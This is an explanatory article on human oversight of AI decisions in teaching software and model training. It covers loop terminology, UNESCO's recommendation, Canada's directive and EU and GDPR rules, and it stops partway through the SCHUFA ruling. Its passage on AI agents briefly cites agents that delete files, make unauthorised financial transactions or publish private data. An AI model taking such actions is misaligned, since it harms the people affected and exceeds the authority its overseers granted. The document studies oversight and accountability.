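# Human review of AI decisions in training systems, and the rule that irreversible decisions need a human

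## What machines decide in training, and where a person can step in

Human review of AI decisions in training means that a person checks, changes or stops what a machine proposes while somebody, or another machine, is learning. The proposal may be a pupil's next exercise, a mark for an essay, an accusation of cheating, or the next movement of a robot whose control software is still learning. The builders of such a system must decide who makes the final decision, and a rule that recurs in law and ethics requires a human to make it when it can't be undone.

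When a student nurse on an online course in calculating drug doses finishes a problem, the software picks the next one. Such software is common. *Las tecnologías emergentes y la docencia* (2021), a summary by Spain's educational technology institute, INTEF, of a study for the European Commission, names Khan Academy and Squirrel AI as platforms that recommend activities based on what the learner or earlier users have done. The tutoring programs it describes contain a model of the subject, a model of how to teach it and a "learner model" with data about the student. An algorithm combines these to imitate a teacher's judgement and propose an activity. If the choice is poor, the student loses a quarter of an hour, and her tutor can set something else the next day.

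When the student hesitates partway through the next problem, the software shows a hint. Nobody can take the hint back, but a new problem of the same type mostly makes up for it. At the end of the unit, the software marks her work. It compares numerical answers with the correct figures and uses a language model or another program that can score prose to mark written explanations. A tutor who spots a mistake the next morning can correct the mark if nobody has acted on it overnight.

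Then a program that compares answers, or monitors her through a webcam, flags her test as suspicious. Her tutor can delete the flag in a second, but if a disciplinary panel has already seen the file, its members may still suspect her. Finally, software can work out whether she passes the course by comparing her scores with a threshold. The college can reverse that result the next day, but this comes too late if the hospital placement that depended on it has already gone to another student.

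According to Stéphan Vincent-Lancrin, who writes on education for the OECD, the software generally detects something about a learner, makes a diagnosis such as a recommendation, and in some cases acts on it, usually under a person's supervision.

"Training system" can also mean the process by which engineers train an AI model. They adjust the model's internal numbers over many examples or trials until its outputs suit them, and people take part along the way. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) mentions two uses of human feedback at this stage, rewarding the model when its decisions agree with a person's and having it learn by imitation. A person may also intercept the model's actions while it learns and block one before it does damage. When one AI system helps build another, a person may have to accept or reject the changes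 it proposes to a training run.

This section covers teaching software and model training together because in both, a machine proposes a decision and the trainer can accept, change or block it. "Trainer" here means the person with authority over the training, whether a teacher, tutor, instructor, examiner or the engineer who oversees a model. A wrong mark affects a student, whereas a wrong action by a half-trained model may damage equipment or teach the model a bad habit that shows up months later.

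### In, on and out of the loop

With a *human in the loop*, the machine's decision takes effect only after a person approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the decision takes effect by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a *human out of the loop*, the machine acts and nobody supervises the individual decision. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If a teacher is ill, for example, the marks stay in draft if she was in the loop but go out if she was on the loop. In *Humanwashing*, a critique of the whole vocabulary, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) treat whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or waits for a positive instruction as one of the basic design choices.

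Inria's *Teacher in the Loop* (2022) gives teachers a rule of thumb for choosing which arrangement suits which decision. The teacher's role depends on how likely harm is and how severe it would be. Inria, the French national research institute for computer science, wrote the page for AI4T, a European course that trains teachers to use AI. The rule comes from the study that INTEF summarised, a 2020 report by Riina Vuorikari, Yves Punie and Marcelino Cabrera for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

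Inria puts the teacher in the loop for software that marks high-stakes exams or diagnoses a learning disability, where a mistake can cost the learner an opportunity. The teacher reviews the software's recommendation, with enough information to judge it, before anyone carries it out. For a platform that suggests the next learning activity, the teacher only needs to keep an overview. Inria calls this "over the loop", which corresponds to "on the loop". An educational app that a child uses outside school, with a low probability and severity of harm, needs no teacher.

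Harm can be likely or unlikely, and severe or minor, and those examples cover three of the four combinations. Inria's text gives no example of harm that is severe but unlikely. A good exam-marking program belongs in that category because it seldom errs, but an error may seriously harm a candidate. For such a program, the wording of the rule matters. INTEF's version calls for a human when potential harm is both severe and highly probable. Read literally, that would let an accurate marking program run alone, though INTEF's own exam example depends only on severity. Inria asks for review wherever a decision could have serious implications for the learner, which would keep the examiner in place however accurate the program became.

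Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) uses the same two axes in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, which is guidance for companies. A footnote adds considerations that the teachers' version leaves out, including whether the harm is reversible, whether the person can obtain recourse, and whether human involvement is feasible. The PDPC's example of the last point is Grab, a ride-hailing company that makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute. Grab does not have a person review each one, partly because no one could and partly because a poor allocation seldom endangers anyone.

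Time also limits where a person can step in during teaching. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends a human in the loop mainly for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, because the person needs time to evaluate each proposal. A tutor can take a week to sign off an exam mark, but a tutor with thirty students can hardly approve every hint, because a hint that arrives ten minutes late is useless.

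DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues against using these labels in military policy in *The End of the Loop*. He points out that whether a person is in the loop or on it depends on where one draws the loop. His example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. The driver is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but only on it if the loop is holding the distance. Similarly, a teacher who chooses the marking criteria and then lets software grade three hundred essays is in the loop for assessing the course, but at best on the loop for marking each essay. Each student cares about their own essay, so the label should apply to each decision separately.

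Usage also varies. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, distinguishes "over the loop" from "on the loop" and gives the person over the loop less power to intervene, or less information to act on. The three positions are also coarse. In a 2021 OECD chapter, the education researcher Inge Molenaar describes control shifting between teacher and technology by degrees. *Six Grades of Automation*, the Technical University of Munich's summary of her model, describes a range from full teacher control to full automation and says that full automation may not be appropriate in education.

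### Override, validation and the errors a reviewer catches

DiNapoli also objects that the loop labels set no minimum quality for the human's involvement. A person may be able to intervene without having to approve anything, and even a person who must approve everything may change nothing. We therefore need separate terms for whether a human can intervene, whether a human must approve, and whether the review changes the outcome.

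A person *overrides* a machine by replacing or canceling what it decided or recommended. A flight instructor overrides a simulator when she cancels an engine failure it had scheduled for a student who is already struggling. INTEF retells an invented scenario in which a virtual assistant proposes groups for a problem-solving exercise. The teacher moves two pupils and tells the assistant, so that it has new data for the next time it forms groups.

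In *human validation*, a person with the authority and information to refuse a decision examines it and approves it before it takes effect. An opportunity to object is not enough. An examiner validates a fail when she reads the script beside the software's proposed mark before signing, but if she selects two hundred proposed marks and presses "confirm all", she approves them without validating any. This difference can determine which data protection rules apply, because a *solely automated decision* is one taken without meaningful human involvement, and pressing a button may not count as meaningful.

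AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, raise the same problem on a smaller scale. An *approval prompt* is an agent's request for permission before it takes an action. For example, an agent tidying a college's course files might ask the administrator before deleting last year's submissions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person who answers such prompts is usually also the person who wants the task finished.

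*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. A driving examiner shows this bias if he sees a learner brake in good time in the simulator but leaves the software's record of "late braking" unchanged. Estimates of how strong this tendency is among reviewers vary between experiments.

The *detection rate* is the share of a machine's wrong decisions that a human reviewer notices and corrects. If software misgrades 20 essays out of 400 and the teacher corrects 15 of those, her detection rate is 75 per cent. In ordinary work nobody knows how many errors there were, because the missed ones look like correct marks. The number of overrides is no substitute, because a teacher who changes 2 per cent of marks may be supervising excellent software or may have stopped reading. One remedy that Mitchell and colleagues propose is to plant known errors in the machine's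 output and see whether the overseer catches them. A school could slip ten deliberately wrong marks into a batch, count how many the teacher corrected, and remove the rest before any student saw them.

### Degrees of reversibility

An *irreversible decision* is one whose effects are permanent, or so difficult or slow to undo that much of the harm remains. The second part of the definition applies more often in education, where few decisions have permanent effects but many are hard to repair.

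A badly chosen exercise is easy to correct. If the software gives a pupil long division before she has mastered subtraction, the teacher can notice and pick something else. The pupil has wasted a lesson and may be discouraged, but a program that repeats the mistake all year does more lasting harm than one bad choice.

A wrong mark is only partly reversible, even while an appeal is open. Suppose software gives an essay 48 when a fair reading would give 58, and the pass mark is 50. The exam board can restore the ten marks, but not the weeks the student spent waiting. An appeal also helps only students who suspect the error, know they can appeal and are willing to do so, so the wrong mark stands for everyone else.

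Suppose the same 48 goes to a university in August, the university gives the student's place to another applicant, and the board corrects the mark in October. By then the course is full and has been running for weeks, so the student must wait a year or study something else. An institution can nearly always undo a decision by changing a record, but putting the student back where she would have been depends on other people who acted on that record in good faith. The three weeks of an appeal period may therefore matter more than the type of decision. A mark that a teacher could safely leave to software in May may need a human's approval on the last day before the results go out.

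Training AI models also involves both reversible and irreversible decisions. Engineers save copies of a model as it learns, so if a change to the training run makes the model worse, they can return to an earlier copy and lose only the computing time spent since. They cannot undo effects outside the training run this way. Mitchell and colleagues list agents that delete files, carry out unauthorised financial transactions or make private data public. A deleted file may survive in a backup, but people who have read a published medical record still know what it says after the company takes the page down.

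### Where the phrase comes from

"Human in the loop" originally referred to a person in a control loop. In such a loop, a sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, a motor or valve acts, and the sensor measures again. In a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, M. J. Pedelty roughly divided control systems, as DiNapoli recounts, into those with a human in this loop and those without.

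Aviation and robotics soon needed finer distinctions. In the engineer Thomas Sheridan's "supervisory control", which *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) quotes as a founding idea, people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop. Many writers would now call that a human *on* the loop. Wilson and colleagues add that when Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied "out-of-the-loop" performance in 1995, they were chiefly concerned with operators who lacked information and had lost track of what the system was doing. In that older sense, a teacher who has an approval button but can't see the student's work is out of the loop.

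The distinction between having a human in, on or out of the loop became widely known through discussion of weapons. Intentful's newsletter article *Human In The Loop Required. Or was that On the Loop?* quotes a prediction in a US Air Force planning document of 2009 that humans would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and monitor the execution of certain decisions. Human Rights Watch, which campaigned against autonomous weapons, defined the terms in 2012, and DiNapoli reproduces its definitions. A robot with a human in the loop can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, an operator oversees the robot and can override it. With the human out of the loop, the robot needs no human input.

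Machine learning gave the phrase a third meaning, in which the human supplies data. *Society-in-the-Loop* counts workers who label examples for a learning algorithm, and also anyone who improves a spam filter by marking an email as spam. Such a person doesn't authorise anything and may not know that the system exists. Mitchell and colleagues argue that all three meanings now apply to the user of an AI agent, who is supposed to prevent harm, like a pilot, and authorise consequential actions, like a weapons operator, and whose answers the agent's developer may use as training data.

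Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the metaphor for most decisions. They accept it for training, where human feedback changes the model, but warn that such learning loops were never designed for oversight. A deployed decision system usually gets no such feedback. A marking program sends a grade to the student and the registry, and unless somebody complains, nothing comes back to show that the grade was wrong.

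## The rule that irreversible decisions go to a human: UNESCO's text and Canada's directive

Two official documents state the rule most directly. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) is non-binding guidance for all member states of the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most of Canada's federal departments and applies the rule through a scored questionnaire.

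### Paragraphs 26 and 36 of the Recommendation

UNESCO's General Conference adopted the text on 23 November 2021. Under paragraph 26, whoever chooses to use AI should be able to show that the method suits a legitimate aim, respects human rights and rests on sound science. Under the same paragraph, "final human determination should apply" to decisions whose effects are irreversible or difficult to reverse, or that may involve life and death.

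The words "difficult to reverse" extend the rule well beyond permanent effects, to cases such as a wrong mark that costs a student her university place. But the rule covers only decisions "understood to have" such effects, so somebody has to recognise the effects in advance, and a college that regards every fail as open to appeal may never do so. UNESCO also leaves "final human determination" undefined, so although the paragraph clearly requires a human in the loop, it does not clearly require human validation. An examiner who presses "confirm all", for example, has arguably determined every mark in the batch.

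Paragraph 36 is more permissive. It allows people to rely on AI systems because they work well, and to cede control to them "in limited contexts", but humans remain responsible. "As a rule", nobody should cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems, but the paragraph does not mention decisions that are irreversible but not lethal. A college that let software expel students could therefore cite paragraph 36 in its defence, since people chose to hand over control and still answer for the results. It is better to read paragraph 26 as a limit on that freedom, because otherwise its sentence on irreversible effects would add nothing.

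UNESCO's General Conference asks states to apply the recommendation "on a voluntary basis", through legislation or other measures that fit their constitutions. Because the recommendation is not a treaty, a student can't win a case on paragraph 26 alone unless her country has written the rule into its law. The recommendation covers every stage of an AI system's life, from research and design to termination, so it applies to engineers who train a model as well as schools that use one.

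### How Canada's directive sorts decisions

The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees how Canada's federal government manages itself. Its directive took effect on 1 April 2019 and gave departments a year to comply. The directive is an internal policy rather than an Act of Parliament, but departments must follow it. The Board can respond to a breach with any measure the Financial Administration Act allows. A department that cannot meet a requirement may ask a government review board for an exception.

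The directive covers "administrative decisions", which officials make under legal powers and which affect somebody's rights, privileges or interests. It applies to about 97 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive also covers systems that only give an officer a score or a recommendation, so a department can't avoid it by placing a person at the end of the process. European data protection law, by contrast, applies its strictest rule only to solely automated decisions.

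The directive does not cover most teaching in Canada, because the provinces run the schools and it does not bind provincial governments. Federal departments, however, do train their own staff and license some professions. The directive also does not cover model training while it remains research or testing, but it applies once a system's outputs affect real people.

A department begins with an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that it completes when it designs the system and again before launch, and then publishes. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data are worth 55 points and questions about the decision's impact are worth 52. The remaining questions concern the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. Reversibility is one of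 several topics in the impact questions, alongside rights, health, income and the environment.

Another 41 questions cover safeguards, such as audit trails and consultation. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for safeguards may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, then places the system at one of four levels. The table combines the current score bands with the duties in the directive's 2023 edition.

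| Level | Score | Effects the decision will often have | Who makes the final decision | Peer review | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | Software may | None | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | Software may | At least one expert, or publication in a journal | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human | At least one expert, or publication in a journal | The department's deputy head |
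| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A human | At least two experts, or publication in a journal | The Treasury Board |

At Levels III and IV, the department must also build in specific points at which a person can intervene before the final decision. Other duties increase with the level. Staff need no special training in the system at Level I, but they must complete courses at Level III. At Level IV they must repeat the courses, and the department must verify that they have. From Level II up, the department must tell people in plain language that software is involved.

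The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that prioritises employment insurance claims reports a score of 30 points on an older version of the questionnaire. That score put the system at Level I, at the lower end of the scale, so no person had to take part directly in each decision. The software affects which claims staff handle first, and an official can move a claim up the queue the next day, though the delay may matter to a family waiting for money.

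Because the level depends on the total score, irreversibility alone can't trigger the requirement for a human decision. A system that scored the maximum on every impact question and nothing elsewhere would have 52 points out of 169, or 31 per cent, which is Level II. Under the instructions, departments should choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know which answer is right. If nobody knows whether an effect can be undone, the system is scored as though the risk were at its lowest, whereas someone worried about irreversible mistakes would assume the risk was at its highest.

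### What the later amendments changed

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on the legal rules that AI agents need, reports that the 2023 amendments extended the directive to the government's internal services. A federal department that used software to pass or fail its own trainees would now have to consider the directive. The amendments also required departments to publish the impact assessment and peer review findings before launch.

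The current edition of Canada's directive dates from 24 June 2025. *Progress on AI in government*, a Government of Canada list of measures, gives the main changes as more transparency, more accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring. It mentions no change to the human-decision rule. In the government's instructions for the updated questionnaire, the extent of human involvement is still one of the requirements that increase with the impact level. Older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting an American AI risk framework to Canada.

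The Government of Canada's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the rule that a human makes the final decision at Levels III and IV. It added that people must review the system's output at those levels for accuracy and appropriateness. At Levels I and II, software could still decide alone, but staff would be able to override it. Departments would also have to record overrides and complaints and use them to correct problems.

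The final edition numbers its sections differently from the draft, so the wording may also have changed. A human very likely must still make the final decision at the two upper levels, though this is not certain from these documents. The 2023 rule settled who must approve a decision. The draft also gave staff the power to intervene at the lower levels and required evidence of whether they ever changed anything, and these additions would matter in practice.

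### A pilot's licence on the scale

In a hypothetical case, a federal department licenses commercial pilots and buys software that analyses their regular simulator tests. The software picks each pilot's next practice exercise, can suspend a licence for two weeks until a retest, and can recommend that the department revoke a licence.

The choice of exercise probably isn't an administrative decision, because it doesn't affect anybody's rights. The two-week suspension does, but its effects are short and mostly reversible, which fits Level II. Revocation fits Level III. The department can issue a new licence if it finds a mistake, but by then the airline may have hired somebody else, and the pilot will have lost months of flying. A lifetime ban would fit Level IV.

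The questionnaire may lead to a different result. Suppose the revocation system scores 40 points for impact, 15 for data, 10 for the project and 6 each for the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The total is 83 points, or 49 per cent, which is Level II. Under the 2023 edition, the software could then revoke licences by itself.

If the software also read medical files and cockpit recordings, the data questions might add 10 points and raise the total to 93, or 55 per cent. That would put the system at Level III, where an officer has to make each decision. Strong safeguards could then reduce the score by 15 per cent to about 79 points. The level appears to depend on this reduced score, so the system would return to Level II. Because the pilot's loss is the same in all these versions, a careful department would have an officer decide whatever the total.

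### Why a person should decide

The simplest argument for the rule is that a mistake does less harm when somebody can undo it. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions, 20 are wrong, and 15 of the people affected complain. If the decisions placed students in practice groups, the college can move those 15 students within a week. If they decided who got a hospital placement that has since begun, the college may be able to do no more than apologize. Appeals can correct many of the mistakes in reversible decisions, but only a check before an irreversible decision takes effect can prevent the harm.

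Software makes this worse because it repeats its mistakes. A tired examiner may misread a few scripts, but a marking program that misreads one kind of answer does so for every candidate who gives it. The college can rerun the whole batch before it releases the marks, but it can't redo a year of admissions decided on them.

This argument supports a check, but not necessarily one by a human. A second program or a two-day delay might catch the same errors. Supporters of a human decision therefore need further reasons, and the most common is that someone must answer for the result. UNESCO wants it always to be possible to attribute responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity. A pilot who has lost her licence can question an officer about his reasons, and the department can discipline him if he was careless, but it makes no sense to question or discipline a program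 in this way.

The reference to legal entities weakens the argument, though. A department can be liable for its software without an officer who signs each decision. Canada's directive already makes a named senior official responsible for the whole system. Assigning another person to each decision may blur responsibility if that person is blamed for errors they lacked the time or information to find. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional law, raises the question of whether a human's presence creates accountability or is largely symbolic. That presence creates some accountability only if the person had a real ability to refuse the decision.

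The remaining argument concerns the person affected. In 1992 the European Commission wrote of automated decisions that "human judgment must have its place" (quoted in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, 2025). A program uses the facts its designers chose to include. A person can hear that a candidate's father died the week before a test, decide that this matters, and offer another date. Even if the result stays the same, the candidate has been able to put her case to someone who can understand it.

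Some candidates would rather be judged by the program, especially if past examiners treated them unfairly. Their preference weakens the claim that everybody is owed a human decision, but people could still have a right to ask for one. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), which brings together data protection authorities, takes roughly that position. It wants people to be able to obtain a timely human review of automated decisions that could significantly affect their rights. A review of an irreversible decision is timely only if it happens before the decision takes effect.

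Only the argument from cost depends on irreversibility. The other two, that somebody must answer for a decision and that a person is owed a human judgement, also apply to a serious decision that the institution could reverse next month. They support a broader rule than UNESCO's, and they help to explain why Canada's questionnaire also counts effects on rights, health and income.

### Objections to the rule

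Institutions often draw workable lines across gradual differences, as they do with pass marks. They can do the same if critics say that irreversibility is a matter of degree, and that the rule could send every decision to a human or none, depending on its strictness, because every decision takes time that someone can't get back. Institutions can also vary the amount of review. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, recommends in a checklist (EDPS, 2026) that oversight be proportionate to the risk, with more formal and robust processes where the risk is high.

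That reply rebuts the claim that the rule is unworkable, but it leaves open who should decide which decisions need a human. A Canadian department answers the questionnaire about its own project, and a Level III result means more work and a slower launch. Publication and peer review give outsiders a chance to object, but an institution that wants to avoid a human decision could start by answering the questionnaire so that its project scores below Level III.

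The rule is harder to apply when many small, reversible steps add up to an irreversible result. Suppose a mathematics program gives a pupil slightly easier exercises each week because she made mistakes the week before. Her teacher could reverse any of these choices in a minute, so nobody would call any of them irreversible. But by March the pupil has missed half the topics on the advanced exam paper, and the school enters her for the basic one, which rules out the course she wanted to take.

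The best answer is to have a person decide just before the choice becomes irreversible. The teacher doesn't have to approve the exercises, but before the entry deadline she looks at the whole year and decides which paper the pupil should take. She also needs an earlier review, perhaps in November, while there is still time to teach the missing topics. Canada's directive helps a little, because it covers software that makes one decision in a series leading to a final decision, and departments assess the system as a whole. Neither measure helps if nobody has worked out what the series leads to. Engineers face the same problem when they accept fifty small changes to a model's training and can't tell which of them caused an unwanted behavior.

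Waiting for a human can also do irreversible harm. A robot arm that is still learning may swing towards a technician and injure him before anybody can read a request for approval, so it should stop by itself. Defenders of the rule can accept this if they separate temporary protective actions from final ones. The robot stops, and a person decides whether it may start again. Paragraph 36 lets humans cede control in "limited contexts", which could include authorising a machine in advance to stop itself.

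This works well when the temporary action does little harm, but less well for the pilot. If the software suspends her licence to protect passengers and the officer takes six months to review the case, she may lose her job even if he clears her. The rule therefore has to include a deadline for the review and enough staff to meet it. The department also has to decide in advance what happens if the deadline passes, because either letting her fly or keeping her on the ground could do irreversible harm.

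Finally, the human may err more often than the machine. An examiner may be tired or prejudiced, or may defer to the software so completely that he only adds delay. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, describes how Dutch tax authorities used an AI system with human oversight to look for benefit fraud, and wrongly asked over 20,000 parents to repay significant sums. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a human to fix a machine's weaknesses and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both.

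The Dutch case shows that involving a person doesn't guarantee a good result, but it can't show how the software would have done alone. Defenders of the rule can answer that a reviewer doesn't have to be more accurate than the machine on average, as long as he catches some of its errors and seldom overturns its correct decisions. Whether reviewers do this often enough to justify the review has to be measured.

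An institution can also limit the damage an examiner does by letting him block a fail but not impose one. He then can't wrongly fail a student whom the software would have passed. This is a sensible safeguard for history essays, but it is much weaker for pilots or nurses, because a wrong pass may lead to somebody's death.

If good evidence shows that the human makes the results worse, the harm done by wrong decisions becomes an argument against the rule. Its defenders then have to rely on accountability and on what the person affected is owed. Those reasons might justify a few more wrong marks, but could hardly justify many more unsafe pilots. UNESCO's text makes no exception for this case. The Canadian draft's record of overrides would at least help a department discover such a case, if someone later checked whether the officer or the software had been right.

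## European and British law on machine decisions in education

Canada's directive states which decisions need a human, while European law provides for human review through the EU's AI Act and data protection law. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers listed types of software. The company that builds a listed program must make human oversight possible, and the school or college that uses it must appoint people to oversee it. Data protection law has special rules for cases where a machine alone decides something important about a person. A college in the EU must follow both, but a British college mostly deals with data protection law, which Parliament rewrote in 2025.

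Suppose software scores an apprentice electrician's portfolio and a video of her practical test. It gives her 46, below the pass mark of 50, and recommends a fail. An assessor at her college sees the recommendation and clicks "confirm". His click makes almost no difference to how the AI Act treats the software, but under data protection law a great deal depends on what he did before clicking.

### Which educational software is high-risk

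Article 6 of the AI Act makes a system high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, a list of eight areas. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces both texts as amended to 27 July 2026. Point 3 of the annex, on education and vocational training, covers software intended for:

- deciding who gets access or admission to education or training, or assigning people to institutions;
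- evaluating what people have learned, including when the result steers what they learn next;
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or be able to reach;
- monitoring students during tests and detecting prohibited behaviour.

The apprentice's software evaluates what she has learned, so it is high-risk unless an exemption applies. The same applies to a tutoring program that assesses a pupil's answers and gives her an easier exercise, even though her teacher could change that exercise in a minute. Under Inria's rule of thumb, teachers need only an overview of such a program, but the Act puts it in the same class as software that marks a final exam. A program that gives every pupil the same drill without evaluating anyone is not on the high-risk list.

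Point 3 refers throughout to educational and vocational training institutions. An airline that uses software to test its own pilots may therefore need to check point 4, on employment, which includes software that evaluates workers' performance or helps decide on promotion and dismissal. An apprentice is often both a student and an employee, so software that scores apprentices could fall under both points.

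Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also meet one of four conditions. It may perform a narrow procedural task, such as filing uploaded portfolios by module. It may improve something a person has already finished, such as the wording of an assessor's feedback. It may look for patterns in past decisions, such as an assessor marking more harshly in June than in March, provided that it doesn't replace or influence the completed assessments without proper human review. Or it may do preparatory work for an assessment, such as typing out handwritten answers before an examiner reads them.

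The Act always treats a system that profiles people as high-risk when its use is on the list, even if the system meets one of these conditions. Profiling, a term the Act takes from data protection law, means using personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as her performance at work or her reliability. Software that scores a named apprentice's competence comes very close to meeting that definition. The exemptions are therefore mainly useful for clerical tools. A company that relies on one must write down its reasons before it sells the product, and must register the system.

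### The Commission's draft guidelines

The Act required the European Commission to explain these rules, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May and invited comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog. The text on Annex III covers each listed use, including education. The drafts show how the Commission reads the Act, but their wording could still change.

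The most important point for colleges is that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", because a person's presence doesn't change what the software is for. A supplier of marking software can't avoid the Act by adding a "confirm" button and asking assessors in the manual to press it. How people use a system may still be evidence that its task is narrow or preparatory.

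The Commission also reads the four conditions narrowly and treats them as a complete list, so a supplier can't get an exemption by arguing that its product is harmless for some other reason. In the Commission's recruitment examples, a program that extracts information from CVs or schedules interviews can qualify for an exemption, but one that scores applicants' answers is high-risk. By analogy, software that extracts dates and unit codes from a portfolio could be exempt, but software that scores the work in it could not.

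Splitting the product into parts doesn't help the supplier either. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft treats several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about a person. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. If a supplier sold one program that describes what happens in the apprentice's video and another that turns the description into a score, the Commission would look at what the two programs are meant to do together.

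A college can become a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or has it developed. Data Protection Report warns that this happens when an organisation uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. If a department has an ordinary chatbot grade its portfolios, the college could be responsible for technical documentation, risk management and a declaration that the system conforms to the Act. A college that only uses a supplier's product as intended is a deployer and has much lighter duties.

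### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, quotes the article in full in a non-binding guide for companies. The system must enable its overseers to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples apply the text to the apprentice's assessor.

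- They understand the system's abilities and limits and can monitor it. The assessor should be able to notice if it fails everybody whose video is dark.
- They remain aware of automation bias.
- They interpret the output correctly. A score of 46 means one thing if the software is usually within a point of an expert's mark, and another if it is often six points out.
- They can decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
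- They can intervene in its operation or stop it safely, for instance by halting a batch of results.

The assessor must be *able* to do all of these things, but Article 14 does not require him to examine the apprentice's result before it takes effect. The word "reverse" even implies that some outputs will have taken effect before he intervenes. A human on the loop can therefore satisfy the article, and AESIA's guide adds that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable.

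The Act requires human approval for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. These systems recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement can be waived for police, migration, border and asylum work where two checks are deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

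The two-person check on biometric matches has no equivalent for a failed exam, a refused university place or an accusation of cheating. The check also does not cover a camera that only compares an exam candidate's face with her identity card, because Annex III excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm a person's claimed identity. Since the lawmakers wrote an explicit approval rule for biometric matches, it is hard to read a general one into the rest of the article.

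The apprentice's lawyer could still argue that only human approval is enough for a final fail, because Article 14(3) requires oversight to be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider may also specify oversight measures for the college to carry out, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow a system's instructions for use. If those instructions require an assessor to read the portfolio before confirming any fail, the college must comply. Human approval can therefore become compulsory, but this depends on what the supplier wrote or how an authority judges the risk, so two colleges with different software may have different duties.

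Article 26(2) requires the college itself to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An administrator who isn't allowed to change marks wouldn't qualify. But the article sets no minimum number of overseers and no minimum time for a decision. One experienced assessor could therefore be responsible for two thousand apprentices, and an authority that objected would have to show from the circumstances that he lacked support or that the oversight wasn't effective.

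These duties do not bind colleges yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those in education. An apprentice who fails before then has to rely mainly on data protection law and her college's appeal rules.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. A fail that prevents an apprentice from qualifying very likely meets that test. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 give university admissions as an example of a decision that does.

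The article has three exceptions. An organisation may let a machine decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health data.

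A college would struggle to justify automated marking by contract or consent. Assessors marked portfolios long before the software existed, so it is difficult to argue that the training contract makes automated marking necessary. Consent must be free, and an apprentice who believes that refusing will delay her certificate isn't choosing freely. The remaining option is for a country to pass a law authorising its examining bodies to use automated marking, but that law would also have to provide the safeguards.

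A college can avoid these difficulties most easily by involving a person, since Article 22 covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. The central question is then how much that person must do, which the EU's text doesn't define.

### A score that counts as the decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which one company calculated a score and another acted on it (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

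The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when establishing, implementing or ending a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. On SCHUFA's view, only the lender made a decision. OQ could then not have got a proper explanation from either of them, because the lender didn't know how the scoring worked and SCHUFA, which did know, had made no decision.

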